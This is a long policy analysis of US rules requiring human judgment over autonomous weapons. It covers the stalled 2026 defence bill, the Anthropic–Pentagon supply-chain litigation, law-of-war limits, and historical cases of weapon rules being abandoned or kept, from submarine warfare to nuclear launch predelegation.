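The human-judgment provisions are part of a larger defense bill, and its progress has depended on disputes that have little to do with them. On 14 July Senate Democrats blocked debate on the bill, mainly over Trump's war with Iran. Senators voted 50 to 46 to proceed, but the motion needed 60 votes. The House narrowly passed its version on 22 July. Lee (2026), in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*, gives the vote as 216 to 212, while MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* gives 219 to 206. House Republicans also arranged to attach a disputed bill on voter identification.

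By late November, leaders of the two armed services committees were working on a negotiated text, according to Defense Daily's *Defense Watch*. On 3 December John Thune, the Republican Senate majority leader, took the first procedural step on an empty bill that could carry both the defence act and a stopgap to fund the government beyond 11 December. He told reporters that the text might come out that weekend but that talks were continuing, according to Richman (2026), *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA*. On 5 December disputes over Iran and military cooperation with Israel were still open, according to Yeni Şafak's *Hegseth urges Congress to approve $1.5 trillion defense budget*. It was not yet public whether the Senate's human-judgment rules had survived.

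Nguyen proposes that Congress write the revised directive into law once the department issues it. This would make the rule more durable, but Congress would be protecting a text written by the executive. If the new directive were weak, a later secretary would find it harder to strengthen once it was law. The Senate committee's approach avoids this by setting its own minimum before the department issues the directive.

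#### After the November elections

Democrats won control of both chambers in the November 2026 elections and will take over in January. If the current Congress doesn't finish the defence bill, the bill will lapse and the new majority will write the next one. Democratic committee chairs will be able to call witnesses, demand the revised directive and set the agenda for hearings. Given the Pentagon's timetable, a Democratic Senate will almost certainly decide whether to confirm the commander of the new Autonomous Warfare Command. Senators could ask the nominee for commitments on human judgment in return for their votes.

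The new majority can't legislate alone. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and Trump could veto the result. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. Congress did override his veto of a defence bill in January 2021, but that bill also included military pay and hundreds of other provisions that members of both parties wanted. A separate bill on autonomous weapons would not have those provisions to attract votes.

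Congress has more control over funding, because the executive may spend only what Congress appropriates. The administration asked for $53.6 billion to expand drone production through budget reconciliation, a procedure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate. By late November the wider package no longer seemed likely to pass, but not because Congress opposed autonomy. Senate appropriators put $6.2 billion for drones and counter-drone defences into their own bill, including an extra $3 billion for developing and buying drones, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*.

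Congress could also attach a condition to funding, such as barring the use of money to field any autonomous weapon that hasn't passed senior review. Some Democratic senators want to use the same method to end funding for the Iran war. Such a condition would be more precise than a requirement of appropriate judgment, and officials who knowingly spend money that Congress has withheld can face prosecution. It would work well against a new weapon, which needs years of funding, but less well against a software update that lets an existing drone attack without approval, because the update may cost almost nothing and wouldn't appear in the budget.

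### What a supplier can refuse

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows how much a company can achieve by withholding consent. The company signed a $200 million contract in July 2025 and was the first frontier AI developer to put its models on classified government networks. When the Pentagon demanded "all lawful uses", Anthropic dropped all its restrictions except those on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*, Amodei accepted that the military must make operational decisions and said that the two exceptions concerned broad areas of use.

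On 27 February 2026 Trump and Hegseth announced they would remove Anthropic from the government's supply chain. On 3 March Hegseth formally found that Claude posed a "significant supply chain risk", a label officials have traditionally used for companies linked to foreign adversaries. His department's chief information officer then ordered Claude removed within 180 days and barred contractors from using it in department work.

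#### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth relied on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts. One statute, Section 3252, concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. On 27 August a federal judge in California set aside the designation under that statute, reasoning that a company that openly enforces the terms of its contract isn't an adversary committing sabotage. The ruling didn't settle the dispute, because the second statute is broader.

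The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, ruled 2 to 1 that Anthropic's conduct fit this description. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026), the majority reasoned that training Claude to refuse certain tasks manipulates how it works, whatever the motive. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She argued that "manipulate", like the words around it in the Act, should mean something hostile or deceptive, and warned that the government could now label as a supply chain risk any contractor that enforced restrictions it disliked.

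The two courts interpreted different laws, so both could be right about the statutes. They disagree more directly about whether the department punished Anthropic for its speech. The California judge also found that the department had violated the company's First Amendment rights, according to The Vanguard USA, while the D.C. Circuit found that the contract dispute, not the company's public advocacy, led to its exclusion.

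Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. No decision was public by early December.

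Winning would remove the label and let contractors use Claude in defence work again. It wouldn't require the Pentagon to buy Claude or accept Anthropic's two restrictions, and it wouldn't change Directive 3000.09.

#### The termination clause

Memorandum 11 extends the department's position to other suppliers. Agencies must ensure that no company can disable, degrade or prevent the use of an AI system that their staff depend on. As far as the law permits, they must also end contracts with companies, including subcontractors, that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the four policies. Agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year when national security requires it, and must report each exception to two of the president's advisers within 30 days.

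The clause clearly covers a company that could switch off a model in the middle of an operation. It is less clear that it covers a company that states its limits before signing, since the government would know about them and could buy something else. But the Council on Foreign Relations, which published Nguyen and Horowitz, reads the clause as aimed at companies that repeatedly limit government use. After the D.C. Circuit's ruling, a cautious supplier would probably read it that way too.

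If a company refuses, the department loses the time it needs to switch to another model. Suppose that one company's model is six months ahead of its closest rival and that switching to the rival takes three months. The department could lose a few months of performance, but it wouldn't need the first company's permission to change its rule. The refusal would matter much more if a single company were years ahead, or if every leading company refused the same thing. Neither is true now. The Pentagon has turned to other vendors, and the memorandum orders agencies to bring in models from several of them quickly. A company with a long lead in advanced general AI would have more bargaining power, but the government would also have stronger reasons to force it to cooperate.

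### What courts and the law of war require

The law of war applies regardless of what the directive requires. Attackers must distinguish fighters and military objects from civilians and civilian property. They must not attack if they expect the civilian harm to be excessive compared with the military advantage, and they must take feasible precautions to reduce civilian harm. A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions sets out these rules in detail. The United States never ratified it, but accepts the core rules as binding custom.

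None of these rules requires a person to approve each target. They apply to the people who plan, order and carry out attacks, so a commander who sends out an autonomous weapon must judge beforehand what it is likely to encounter. Suppose its software mistakes one civilian vehicle in 100 for a military truck. If 20 civilian vehicles use a road near the front during the search, the expected number of such mistakes is 0.2, but if 1,000 use a city ring road, it is ten. Using the weapon could therefore be lawful on the first road but not on the second. For this reason, the law limits where and how a force uses a weapon more often than it bans the weapon.

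When lawyers review a new weapon, they check whether it can be directed at a specific military target, and some weapons fail this test altogether. Hegseth's counter-drone memorandum sets a goal of 10 days for such reviews. That may be plenty for a net-firing gun, but it is very little for software whose mistakes depend on surroundings in which it was never tested.

The department's own lawyers conduct these reviews, and outsiders have few ways to challenge them. American judges rarely examine decisions about military force. In 2010 the full D.C. Circuit dismissed a suit by the owners of a Sudanese medicine factory that American missiles had destroyed in 1998, because it considered the matter a political question for the elected branches. Anthropic could get a hearing because it was an American company that had lost business under a procurement law. A family abroad that lost a relative to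 an autonomous drone would find it far harder to get one. Prosecutors can charge soldiers with war crimes, but an honest mistake about a target, including a target that software suggested, is usually not a crime.

This makes "any lawful use" a weaker promise than it appears. Nguyen asks whether the AI company, the executive, the courts or Congress should decide what is lawful. On the battlefield, the executive usually decides, unless Congress has written a rule specific enough to leave little room for interpretation.

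### Why it matters which comes first

Suppose, as an invented example, that the Pentagon issued a directive on 15 January 2027 abolishing senior review. Nothing public shows that the real revision would do this. The Pentagon would have to tell the defence committees by 14 February. The committees could hold hearings, and senators could delay confirming the new command's leader, but the secretary could continue the work through Project Agincourt. Some suppliers might refuse to take part, but the Pentagon could replace them. A court would probably dismiss a challenge to the directive itself, and the law of war doesn't require three senior officials to approve a weapon before development.

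All of this would slow the department down without restoring the review. Congress could restore it only with a law that Trump signed or that two-thirds of each chamber supported. The usual opportunity would be the next defence bill, which Congress tends to finish in December. By then the department could have been approving weapons under its new rule for almost a year.

If Congress had already written senior review into law in December 2026, a directive abolishing it would conflict with the statute, and the department's lawyers would have to tell programme managers that the review still applied. To end the review, an administration would need Congress to repeal the law, and Democrats would control both chambers. A ban on spending for unreviewed weapons would be just as hard to remove while it lasted, but Congress would have to renew it each year.

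Even a statute works only if people obey it, and Horowitz notes growing concern that parts of the administration might not feel bound by rules that Congress sets. But an administration that ignored a clear law would need programme managers, lawyers and officers to break it too, whereas under a rewritten directive they would only be following orders.

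## Weapon rules that gave way: submarines, bombing, cluster munitions and landmines

Armed forces have given up rules with stronger legal backing than Directive 3000.09. In 1941 a treaty provision with no expiry date limited what American submarines could do to merchant ships, and the Navy abandoned it on the first afternoon of its war with Japan. The Pentagon's limits on cluster munitions and landmines were only policies, like the directive, and officials replaced them by memorandum.

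### Submarines, 1930 to 1941

In the London naval treaty of 1930, the main naval powers agreed that submarines must follow the same rules as surface warships when dealing with merchant ships. A captain could not sink a merchant ship without first putting its passengers, crew and papers in a place of safety, unless the ship persistently refused to stop or actively resisted. Lifeboats counted as a place of safety only if the weather allowed it and land or another vessel was close by.

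Most of the treaty expired at the end of 1936, but the submarine rule stayed in force indefinitely. The United States, Britain, France, Italy and Japan confirmed it in a protocol in November 1936, according to the law article *Submarine and Place of Safety*. Germany had already agreed to follow the rule whether or not other powers did, according to a British parliamentary debate in Hansard (1935).

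A submarine could hardly obey the rule. Alone on the open sea, it has no safe place to put anyone, according to an article the US Naval Institute published in 1932. It was also too slow and too lightly gunned to frighten many merchant captains into stopping. Its main weapon, the torpedo, works best from hiding, but a submarine captain who obeyed the rule had to surface in view of a ship that might carry a gun and a radio. Hyman Rickover, who later led the US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme, argued in print between the wars that navies would have to abandon such rules whatever the law required, according to the Naval Submarine League's *The US Decision to Conduct*.

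Events in Europe soon supported him. On 3 September 1939, the day Britain declared war, a German submarine sank the British liner Athenia without warning, apparently because its captain mistook her for an armed ship. Within a year Germany had announced that it would sink ships on sight in the waters around Britain.

*Execute Against Japan* (Holwitt, 2009) traces the American decision to debates that began before Pearl Harbor, though it is usually described as a response to the attack. Months earlier, the Navy was debating how to fight Japan at sea, and the Naval War College and experienced submariners argued for unrestricted warfare, according to a review of the book, *'Execute Against Japan' in 'Pitiless Maritime War'* (Doughty, 2016). Planning went ahead while Navy lawyers and the college were still arguing over the official instructions for the conduct of war.

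According to the Naval Submarine League's account, Admiral Thomas Hart, who commanded the Asiatic Fleet, ordered unrestricted warfare two hours after the first Japanese strike without consulting anyone. Admiral Harold Stark, the chief of naval operations, sent his own order from Washington about four and a half hours after the attack began. HistoryNet's *Execute Against Japan* gives the time as 5:52 p.m. and the wording as "Execute against Japan Unrestricted Air and Submarine Warfare."

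Pearl Harbor therefore explains when the Navy made the decision much better than why. Naval leaders reluctantly chose a form of warfare they despised, according to a summary of Holwitt, and they could choose it that quickly because the staff work was already done. A forecast based only on the Navy's official policy on 6 December would have been wrong. This is a reason to watch war plans, exercises and training as closely as the text of Directive 3000.09, and to take seriously the chapter in the April 2026 targeting doctrine that anticipates AI initiating actions.

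American submarines could not make good use of their new freedom at first. Holwitt describes torpedoes that ran too deep, exploded early or hit the target without exploding, and the Navy did not fix them until late 1943. The Navy gave up the rule because it expected to need submarines, long before their torpedoes worked properly.

The United States disregarded the treaty, which nobody had amended. But the head of the Navy ordered this in writing, which is very different from a unit under fire quietly switching off a safeguard. The breach also weakened the rule for others. The Nuremberg judges found that the German admiral Karl Dönitz had violated the 1936 protocol, but they did not base his sentence on those violations, partly because Admiral Chester Nimitz had stated that the United States fought the same way in the Pacific from its first day of war. The protocol is still in force, with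 53 parties, according to *Procès-verbal on Submarine Warfare of the Treaty of London, 1936* (1936), an entry in the Swedish legal database lagen.nu.

### Bombing, 1939 to 1942

Britain took more than two years to abandon its limits on bombing. In June 1938 Prime Minister Neville Chamberlain told the House of Commons that bombers must not deliberately attack civilians, must aim only at military objectives they could identify, and must take reasonable care not to hit civilians nearby. On 1 September 1939 President Franklin Roosevelt asked the European powers to promise not to bomb civilian populations or unfortified cities, provided their opponents did the same. Britain, France and Germany agreed.

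Germany bombed Warsaw heavily that month. Britain didn't bomb German cities in return, partly because it was weaker in the air and did not want to provoke raids on its own cities. Its bombers instead attacked warships and dropped leaflets over Germany.

German fighters put the first serious pressure on the rule. On 18 December 1939 they shot down about half of the 22 British bombers that had reached the German coast in daylight. After losses like these, the Royal Air Force switched to bombing mostly at night, when crews had great trouble finding anything smaller than a town.

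On 15 May 1940, five days after Winston Churchill replaced Neville Chamberlain as prime minister, the War Cabinet allowed attacks on oil plants and railways in the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region. German bombers had destroyed the centre of Rotterdam the day before, and the German army was breaking through in France. The targets were still military objectives, but they were in the middle of towns and crews were now aiming at them in the dark.

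On the night of 24 August, German crews bombed central London, probably because they had lost their way. Britain bombed Berlin the next night, and in September Germany began its mass raids on London. In December, after the German raid on Coventry in November, Britain sent bombers to Mannheim with orders to aim at the town centre.

In August 1941 a civil servant, David Bensusan-Butt, reported on photographs that crews had taken as they dropped their bombs. Of the aircraft whose crews believed they had attacked the target, only one in three had come within five miles of it, and over the Ruhr only one in ten had.

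A circle with a five-mile radius covers about 79 square miles. If a factory covers a quarter of a square mile and the bombs of the successful third fall evenly across the circle, roughly one bomb in a thousand would hit the factory. The Air Staff could have decided to stop bombing at night until its crews could navigate, but bombing was almost the only way Britain had of attacking Germany itself, so the Air Staff chose a larger target. A directive of 14 February 1942 told Bomber Command to concentrate on the morale of the civilian population, especially industrial workers. The next day Charles Portal, the chief of the air staff, made clear that crews should aim at built-up areas and not at the dockyards or aircraft factories within them.

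For most of this period officials reinterpreted the rule. They still described their targets as military, but the area they counted as the target grew from a factory to the district around it. A loose reading of "specific target group" could stretch in the same way, from one tank formation to every tank nearby. The 1942 directive rewrote the rule, but the new version mostly matched what crews were already doing.

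Bomber Command also kept attacking the centres of German cities after it had lost the technical excuse for doing so. By 1944 new navigation aids and marking techniques let British bombers hit French railway yards at night with fair accuracy, yet the attacks on city centres continued until the spring of 1945. Officials who loosen a rule because a machine isn't good enough may not tighten it again when the machine improves.

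### Cluster munitions and the 1% limit

A cluster munition opens in the air and scatters dozens or hundreds of bomblets. Some fail to explode and can kill people who find them years later.

On 30 May 2008 more than a hundred states agreed on a treaty banning most of these weapons. The United States had stayed out of the talks. Its officials wanted a technical fix that would leave the weapons harmless after a war. On 19 June Defense Secretary Robert Gates signed a policy that would limit American forces, from 2019, to cluster munitions that left no more than 1% of their bomblets unexploded. The requirement was "unwaiverable", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cluster Munitions* (2019).

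American and British forces used between 1.8 and 2 million bomblets in the first three weeks of the 2003 Iraq war. At the new standard's 1% failure rate, they would have left up to 20,000 duds. The 2% to 5% rates that manufacturers claimed would have left up to 100,000, and the 10% to 30% rates that mine clearers often reported would have left 180,000 to 600,000. The new standard was therefore demanding, and each service was to verify for itself that its weapons met it.

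The US State Department's *Q&A on New DoD Cluster Munitions Policy* (2008), a cable that gave American embassies answers for allied governments, justified the ten-year delay by explaining that the military could not give up the capabilities of cluster munitions until it had suitable replacements. The Army stopped buying one rocket warhead in December 2008 because up to 5% of its bomblets failed. But about 80% of American cluster munitions were in the Army's artillery stocks, and research programmes to replace artillery-delivered bomblets began only in 2018, according to the Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *United States*.

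Deputy Secretary of Defense Patrick Shanahan replaced the cluster munitions rule on 30 November 2017, thirteen months before its limit would have taken effect. His memorandum cited adversaries' new capabilities and several years of underfunding of replacements. He and the American commander in the Pacific also pointed to a possible war with North Korea. Under the new policy, regional commanders could use the old weapons in extreme situations, and the Pentagon would keep them until it had enough better ones. The policy set no deadline for this.

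Ryan Boone, an analyst quoted in the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments' *Pentagon Eases Restrictions on Cluster Munitions*, defended the change as a stopgap that mostly kept to the 2008 policy. He said insisting on the deadline would have created a "self-imposed capability gap". The Pentagon did keep the 1% standard for new purchases, although it added an alternative for bomblets that disarm or destroy themselves within 15 minutes, according to The War Zone's *Here's What You Need to Know*. But the deadline was the only part of the policy that would have forced anyone to give up a weapon. Senior Pentagon officials told Human Rights Watch that the deadline had been an aspirational goal, which is hard to reconcile with the policy's description of it as "unwaiverable".

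The new autonomy directive could fail in the same way. Any promise of rigorous testing depends on having enough testers, and the proposed cut to the Pentagon's operational test office would leave fewer of them. In a few years an official could truthfully say that the tests are not ready and the weapon is needed.

Congress had meanwhile passed a law applying a 1% limit to sales and transfers, which remained in force after the policy ended. *Statement on Cluster Munitions* (Welch, 2026) reports that it was still law in September 2026. President Joe Biden was still able to send Ukraine older cluster munitions in 2023, because another statute lets a president override such restrictions when he finds that vital national security interests require it. But Biden had to make that finding himself and answer for it publicly, whereas Shanahan had needed only a memorandum to end the policy.

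Dropping the rule did not immediately lead to confirmed use. The National's *Wars in Ukraine and Middle East fuel casualties from cluster munitions* (2026) reports that American forces have confirmed no cluster strike since a single attack in Yemen in 2009, and that researchers could not verify allegations that Israel or the United States used the weapons in Iran this year. The 2017 policy was still in force in March 2026, when the American commander in the Middle East condemned Iran's cluster munitions as inherently indiscriminate. A month earlier, reports had emerged that the Pentagon had signed a deal to buy at least $210 million worth of new cluster munitions from an Israeli state-owned company, according to Human Rights Watch's *US Central Command Contradicts Cluster Munition Policy* (2026).

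### Landmines under three presidents

American landmine policy has changed with almost every president. Bill Clinton was an early advocate of a ban in the 1990s, but the United States never joined the 1997 Ottawa treaty, which forbids antipersonnel mines, because it wanted to keep them to defend South Korea. George W. Bush dropped the goal of joining in 2004.

In June 2014 Barack Obama's administration stopped producing and acquiring antipersonnel mines and promised to look for ways to join the treaty eventually, as Just Security reported. Later that year it barred American forces from using them outside the Korean Peninsula. Donald Trump cancelled this policy in January 2020. The White House said the Pentagon had found that the limits could put American troops at a "severe disadvantage". The new policy allowed commanders in any region to use mines that destroy or deactivate themselves, according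 to the Stimson Center's *The US Just Gave Greater Legitimacy to Landmines*.

Biden restored most of the limits in June 2022, including a ban on transfers. In November 2024 he made an exception and approved antipersonnel mines for Ukraine, but left the text of his policy unchanged. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin said that Ukrainian forces needed something to slow the Russians down (Mutalov (2024), in *U.S. to Supply Landmines to Ukraine*). Biden approved a second batch twelve days after the first, according to a Stimson Center analysis.

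By December 2025 Trump had rescinded Biden's landmine policy. In a memorandum of 2 December, reproduced by the Forum on the Arms Trade, the Department of War (2025) ordered a review and a recommended new policy within 90 days. Pete Hegseth, who signed it, had settled the main questions before the review began by listing what he expected from it, including no geographic limits and authority for regional commanders to use mines, and left the staff to work out the details.

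An interim policy with both of those features took effect immediately. The 90 days ended on 2 March 2026, but no final policy had become public by early December, so the interim text is the latest available. The revision of Directive 3000.09 is also overdue.

The delay has already left Human Rights Watch, one of the best-informed groups in the field, unsure which American landmine rule applied while a war was under way. Photographs and location data suggest that American aircraft may have scattered anti-vehicle mines near Iranian villages in March 2026. In its Letter to Secretary Hegseth on US Landmines in Iran (2026), the group asked whether this had happened and what American landmine policy now was.

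Some restrictions have survived the reversals. Both of Trump's policies allow only mines that destroy or deactivate themselves, and the interim text requires every activated mine to be built to self-destruct within 30 days, whether a soldier places it or an aircraft drops it. An international protocol that the United States has joined already requires such features in antipersonnel mines delivered from a distance. These limits restrict commanders little, since a mine that lasts 30 days is usually enough to protect a flank.

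### Leaving the Ottawa treaty

In March 2025, ministers from Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland recommended that their countries leave the Mine Ban Treaty, and Finland's prime minister followed in April. All five countries border Russia (Poland and Lithuania through its Kaliningrad territory) and cited its full-scale invasion of Ukraine as their reason. They filed their notices between June and August. The withdrawals took effect six months after each notice, by the end of the year for the three Baltic states and in early 2026 for Finland and Poland, according to *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026).

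None of the five states was at war, and they withdrew lawfully under the treaty's exit clause. Of the four ways a rule can change, this is closest to a rewrite. Poland now plans to acquire almost 15 million antipersonnel mines, and Finland plans to start producing a million in 2028, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026).

Ukraine could not leave, because the treaty does not let a country withdraw while it is fighting a war. In July 2025 it announced that it was suspending the treaty instead, and the other members replied that the treaty does not allow suspension. Ukraine has continued to produce and use mines, some of them 3D-printed or dropped from drones. The ban on wartime withdrawal therefore did not keep mines out of the war. It may also have encouraged Ukraine's neighbours to leave early, because a government that expects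 to want a weapon in wartime has good reason to withdraw while it is still at peace.

Norway also borders Russia but stayed in the landmine treaty, so a border with Russia didn't by itself decide whether a state left. Lebanon joined the treaty during a conflict, and 162 states remain members. The related treaty on cluster munitions lost its first member when Lithuania left in March 2025, but there has been no confirmed use of the weapons by a member since states adopted that treaty in 2008, according to Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions* (2026).

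### What brought the rules down

| Rule | Pressure | Who changed it | How long it took | Way of changing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparing merchant crews (1930, 1936) | War; submarines could hardly comply | Admirals Hart and Stark | Hours, after months of planning | Disregard, by written order |
| Bombing only military objectives (1938, 1939) | War; crews could not find targets at night | British War Cabinet and Air Staff | About 29 months of war, in steps | Reinterpretation, then rewrite |
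| US 1% limit on duds (2008) | Late replacements; fear of war with North Korea; new administration | Deputy Secretary Shanahan | Nine years, before the limit took effect | Rewrite |
| US limits on landmines (2014, 2022) | Change of president; war in Ukraine | Trump; Biden for Ukraine | Five and a half years, then three and a half | Rewrite; exception for Ukraine |
| Ottawa treaty in five states | Threat from Russia | National governments | About a year from first announcement | Lawful withdrawal |

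States dropped rules on weapons their commanders considered useful because of war, a nearby threat or a change of government, and often because of two of these together. None of the weapons had suddenly become much better. The torpedoes were faulty, the bombers missed their targets, and the mines and bomblets were old designs. Advanced general AI would put a different kind of pressure on the rules, so these cases can't show what it would do alone. They do suggest that a state could keep a rule through years of technical progress in peacetime and still drop it within days of a war starting, especially if its officers have already planned to fight without it.

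The American changes also moved authority down the chain of command. Shanahan let regional commanders decide when to use unreliable cluster munitions, and Trump's two landmine policies let them decide when to use mines. A revised Directive 3000.09 could similarly let a regional commander approve a weapon that now needs approval from three senior officials. If the directive kept its sentence about human judgment, the Pentagon could correctly say that the central standard had not changed.

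These four cases are all known failures, so they can show how weapon rules fail but not how often. Even if 30 out of 40 such rules had held, a study of four of the ten that failed would find only failures. Some limits on weapons have lasted for generations.

These rules covered the treatment of crews, the choice of targets, the number of duds and where forces may lay mines, but not who decides to fire. The mine rules came closest to that question, because nobody decides at the moment a mine explodes, but the American dispute was mostly about where forces could use mines and how long they would stay dangerous. A rule on human judgment may be easier to drop than these were, since outsiders can count duds in a field but can't see whether a person approved a strike. But it may also have more support inside the armed forces, because a commander who lets machines choose the targets gives up some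 control over what his force does, while submarine captains gave up no control over their own boats when they stopped sparing merchant crews.

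## Weapon rules that lasted, and human control of nuclear launch

The United States gave up germ weapons in 1969 and has not gone back to them, although it later learned that the Soviet Union had cheated on a huge scale. Armies that had gassed each other for much of the First World War mostly did not use gas on the battlefield in the Second. Blinding lasers, which governments banned in 1995, have not become a standard weapon anywhere. Comparing these rules with those on submarines and landmines helps show what makes a weapons rule last. Human control of nuclear launch is the closest precedent for a rule that a person must decide when to use a weapon.

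### Germ weapons, and the state that kept them

On 25 November 1969, President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons entirely, even for retaliation, and dispose of its stocks. It would keep chemical weapons to retaliate against a chemical attack.

Germs were a poor weapon for an army that already had nuclear bombs. They take days to make soldiers ill, sunlight kills many of them, and the wind may carry them the wrong way. But they could still kill a great many people. In Pacific trials during the 1960s, germs sprayed from aircraft infected monkeys many miles downwind. American officials saw this power to kill as a reason to give the weapons up. They reasoned that a cheap weapon that could kill across a whole region would help poor countries against rich ones, so the United States would be safer if nobody developed it.

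In 1975 Senate investigators revealed that the Central Intelligence Agency had kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin despite an order to destroy it. But no later president restarted the weapons programme.

The Soviet Union joined the 1972 treaty that bans developing, making or stockpiling biological weapons, and was one of the three governments that took formal charge of the treaty's documents. At about the same time it expanded its germ weapons programme, much of it inside Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian laboratories. The treaty provided for no inspectors. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, but President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military was responsible. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat who emigrated that year, said his colleagues had assumed that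 the American renunciation of biological weapons was a trick.

A public promise evidently does little to reassure a rival who can't check it. But the United States kept its rule after learning of the Soviet programme, because germ weapons would have added little to its nuclear arsenal. In the two-power game, the United States was better off keeping the rule on its own than matching the Soviet Union.

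### Gas and blinding lasers

When the United States entered the Second World War, a treaty required its submarines to spare merchant crews, but it dropped that rule within hours of Pearl Harbor. It never used gas in battle during the war, even though no treaty barred it from doing so. It did not ratify the 1925 Geneva Protocol on chemical and biological warfare until 1975.

Fear of retaliation explains much of the difference. An army that used gas could expect gas in return within days, on its own troops and perhaps on its cities. Both sides kept stocks so that they could retaliate. An American ship that German bombers sank in the Italian port of Bari in December 1943 was secretly carrying mustard gas in case Germany used gas first. Germany had nerve agents that the Allies lacked, but Hitler's experts wrongly told him that the Allies probably had them too. In July 1944, with German flying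 bombs landing on London, Winston Churchill asked his military staff to study gas attacks on Germany. They advised against such attacks, partly because Germany would respond with gas.

People who could not retaliate had no such protection. Italy used mustard gas against Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, Japan used gas repeatedly in China, and Germany murdered millions of people in gas chambers. If a power required human approval of targets mainly because it feared retaliation, it might keep that requirement against an equal and drop it against an enemy without advanced AI.

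The ban on blinding lasers has lasted for a simpler reason. Armies give up very little by obeying it. It covers only lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently, so armies may still use lasers to measure distances, guide bombs, disable cameras and dazzle people temporarily. In October 1995, the month in which governments adopted the ban, the Pentagon cancelled a rifle-mounted laser that the US Army had been developing and that could damage both optical sights and eyes. A soldier who can see an enemy well enough to blind him can usually shoot him instead. Enemies could also have copied the weapon fairly easily, and troops who often look through binoculars and gun sights would be easy targets for it.

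### Eisenhower's secret delegation

Leaders want nuclear weapons to always work when they order a launch and never go off otherwise. The political scientist Peter Feaver calls this the always/never dilemma, because a measure that serves one aim often harms the other. If only the president can order a launch, an enemy who kills the president may escape retaliation. If many officers can order a launch, one of them may do so by mistake.

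President Dwight Eisenhower began to delegate authority over nuclear weapons in the mid-1950s, when he approved their use to defend American territory against air attack. In May 1957 he authorised broader guidelines, and by late 1959 he had approved instructions that let top commanders use nuclear weapons in an emergency without asking him. According to *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001), commanders could do this only if they had no time or no means to reach higher authority, and only in response to a major attack, such as a missile launch against the United States or a large assault on American forces abroad. The authority lapsed as soon as the commander could reach the president or a successor.

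The instructions mostly did not distinguish nuclear attacks from conventional ones. If Soviet-bloc armies had overrun American troops in West Germany with tanks alone, the American commander in Europe could have started a nuclear war on his own authority.

Eisenhower said that giving such power to a local commander "would be getting pretty far out", and he repeatedly tightened the drafts so that nobody would assume authority "through accident or misinformation". He also wanted a senior Pentagon official to meet the commanders and make sure they all understood the instructions the same way.

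In the Pacific, Admiral Harry Felt nevertheless passed his emergency authority down to the next level of command. His headquarters in Hawaii lost contact with Washington for some part of every day, and the ships and bases of the commanders below him regularly lost contact with Hawaii. An exception for lost communications is narrow only if communications rarely fail. A revised autonomy directive that let a drone choose its own targets whenever its link failed would have the same weakness, since links in Ukraine fail all the time.

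Only six or seven commanders were to read the instructions, and each had to certify that he had shown them to nobody else. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles feared that allies who learned of them would try to restrict American nuclear weapons or expel American forces. A historian mentioned the delegation in print in the early 1980s, but the National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998) provided the first documentary proof. The papers suggest that Presidents Kennedy and Johnson continued the arrangement, and unnamed sources said in 1998 that parts of it still existed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show*. For more than twenty years, anyone relying on public American policy would have been wrong about who could order a nuclear attack.

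The National Security Archive found that the presidents accepted almost automatic use of nuclear weapons against incoming bombers but tried to prevent impulsive use in other circumstances. Directive 3000.09 follows much the same pattern by exempting weapons that defend a base or a ship against a sudden attack.

### Locks that commanders disliked

Eisenhower's delegation remained in place, but John Kennedy tightened control over the weapons themselves. In 1960 members of Congress visiting an air base in Europe had found a lone American sentry guarding German aircraft that carried American nuclear bombs. In June 1962 Kennedy ordered coded locks, called permissive action links, for American nuclear weapons assigned to NATO. Nobody can arm a locked weapon without the right code, so a thief, an ally or a rogue officer who seized one would have trouble using it.

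A lock doesn't rule out delegation, because a president who gives a commander advance authority can also give him the codes. Delegation was meant to allow a launch if the president could not give an order, while the lock was meant to prevent unauthorized use.

Many officers worried more about being unable to fire than about an unauthorized launch. American missile submarines went without coded locks throughout the Cold War. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, later said that Strategic Air Command had set the codes on its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros so that no crew would lack them. The Air Force has denied this. If Blair was right, changing a few digits was enough to leave the presidents who relied on the locks with far less control than they believed they had.

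### Why submarines made tight control cheaper

The same leader could reasonably loosen control in one decade and tighten it in another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that delegating launch authority in advance raises the chance of retaliating after a surprise attack from 70% to 90%, but adds a 0.1% chance each year that somebody uses a nuclear weapon without good cause. A leader who considers failing to retaliate as bad as unjustified use will delegate only if the yearly chance of a surprise attack is above 0.5%, because 20% of 0.5% is 0.1%.

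Now suppose the country has submarines at sea that make retaliation 98% certain without delegation. Delegation can raise that by at most two percentage points, so the leader should refuse it unless the yearly chance of attack is above 5%. This calculation leaves out any attacks that delegation might deter, but delegation can deter a rival only if the rival knows about it, and Eisenhower kept his delegation secret.

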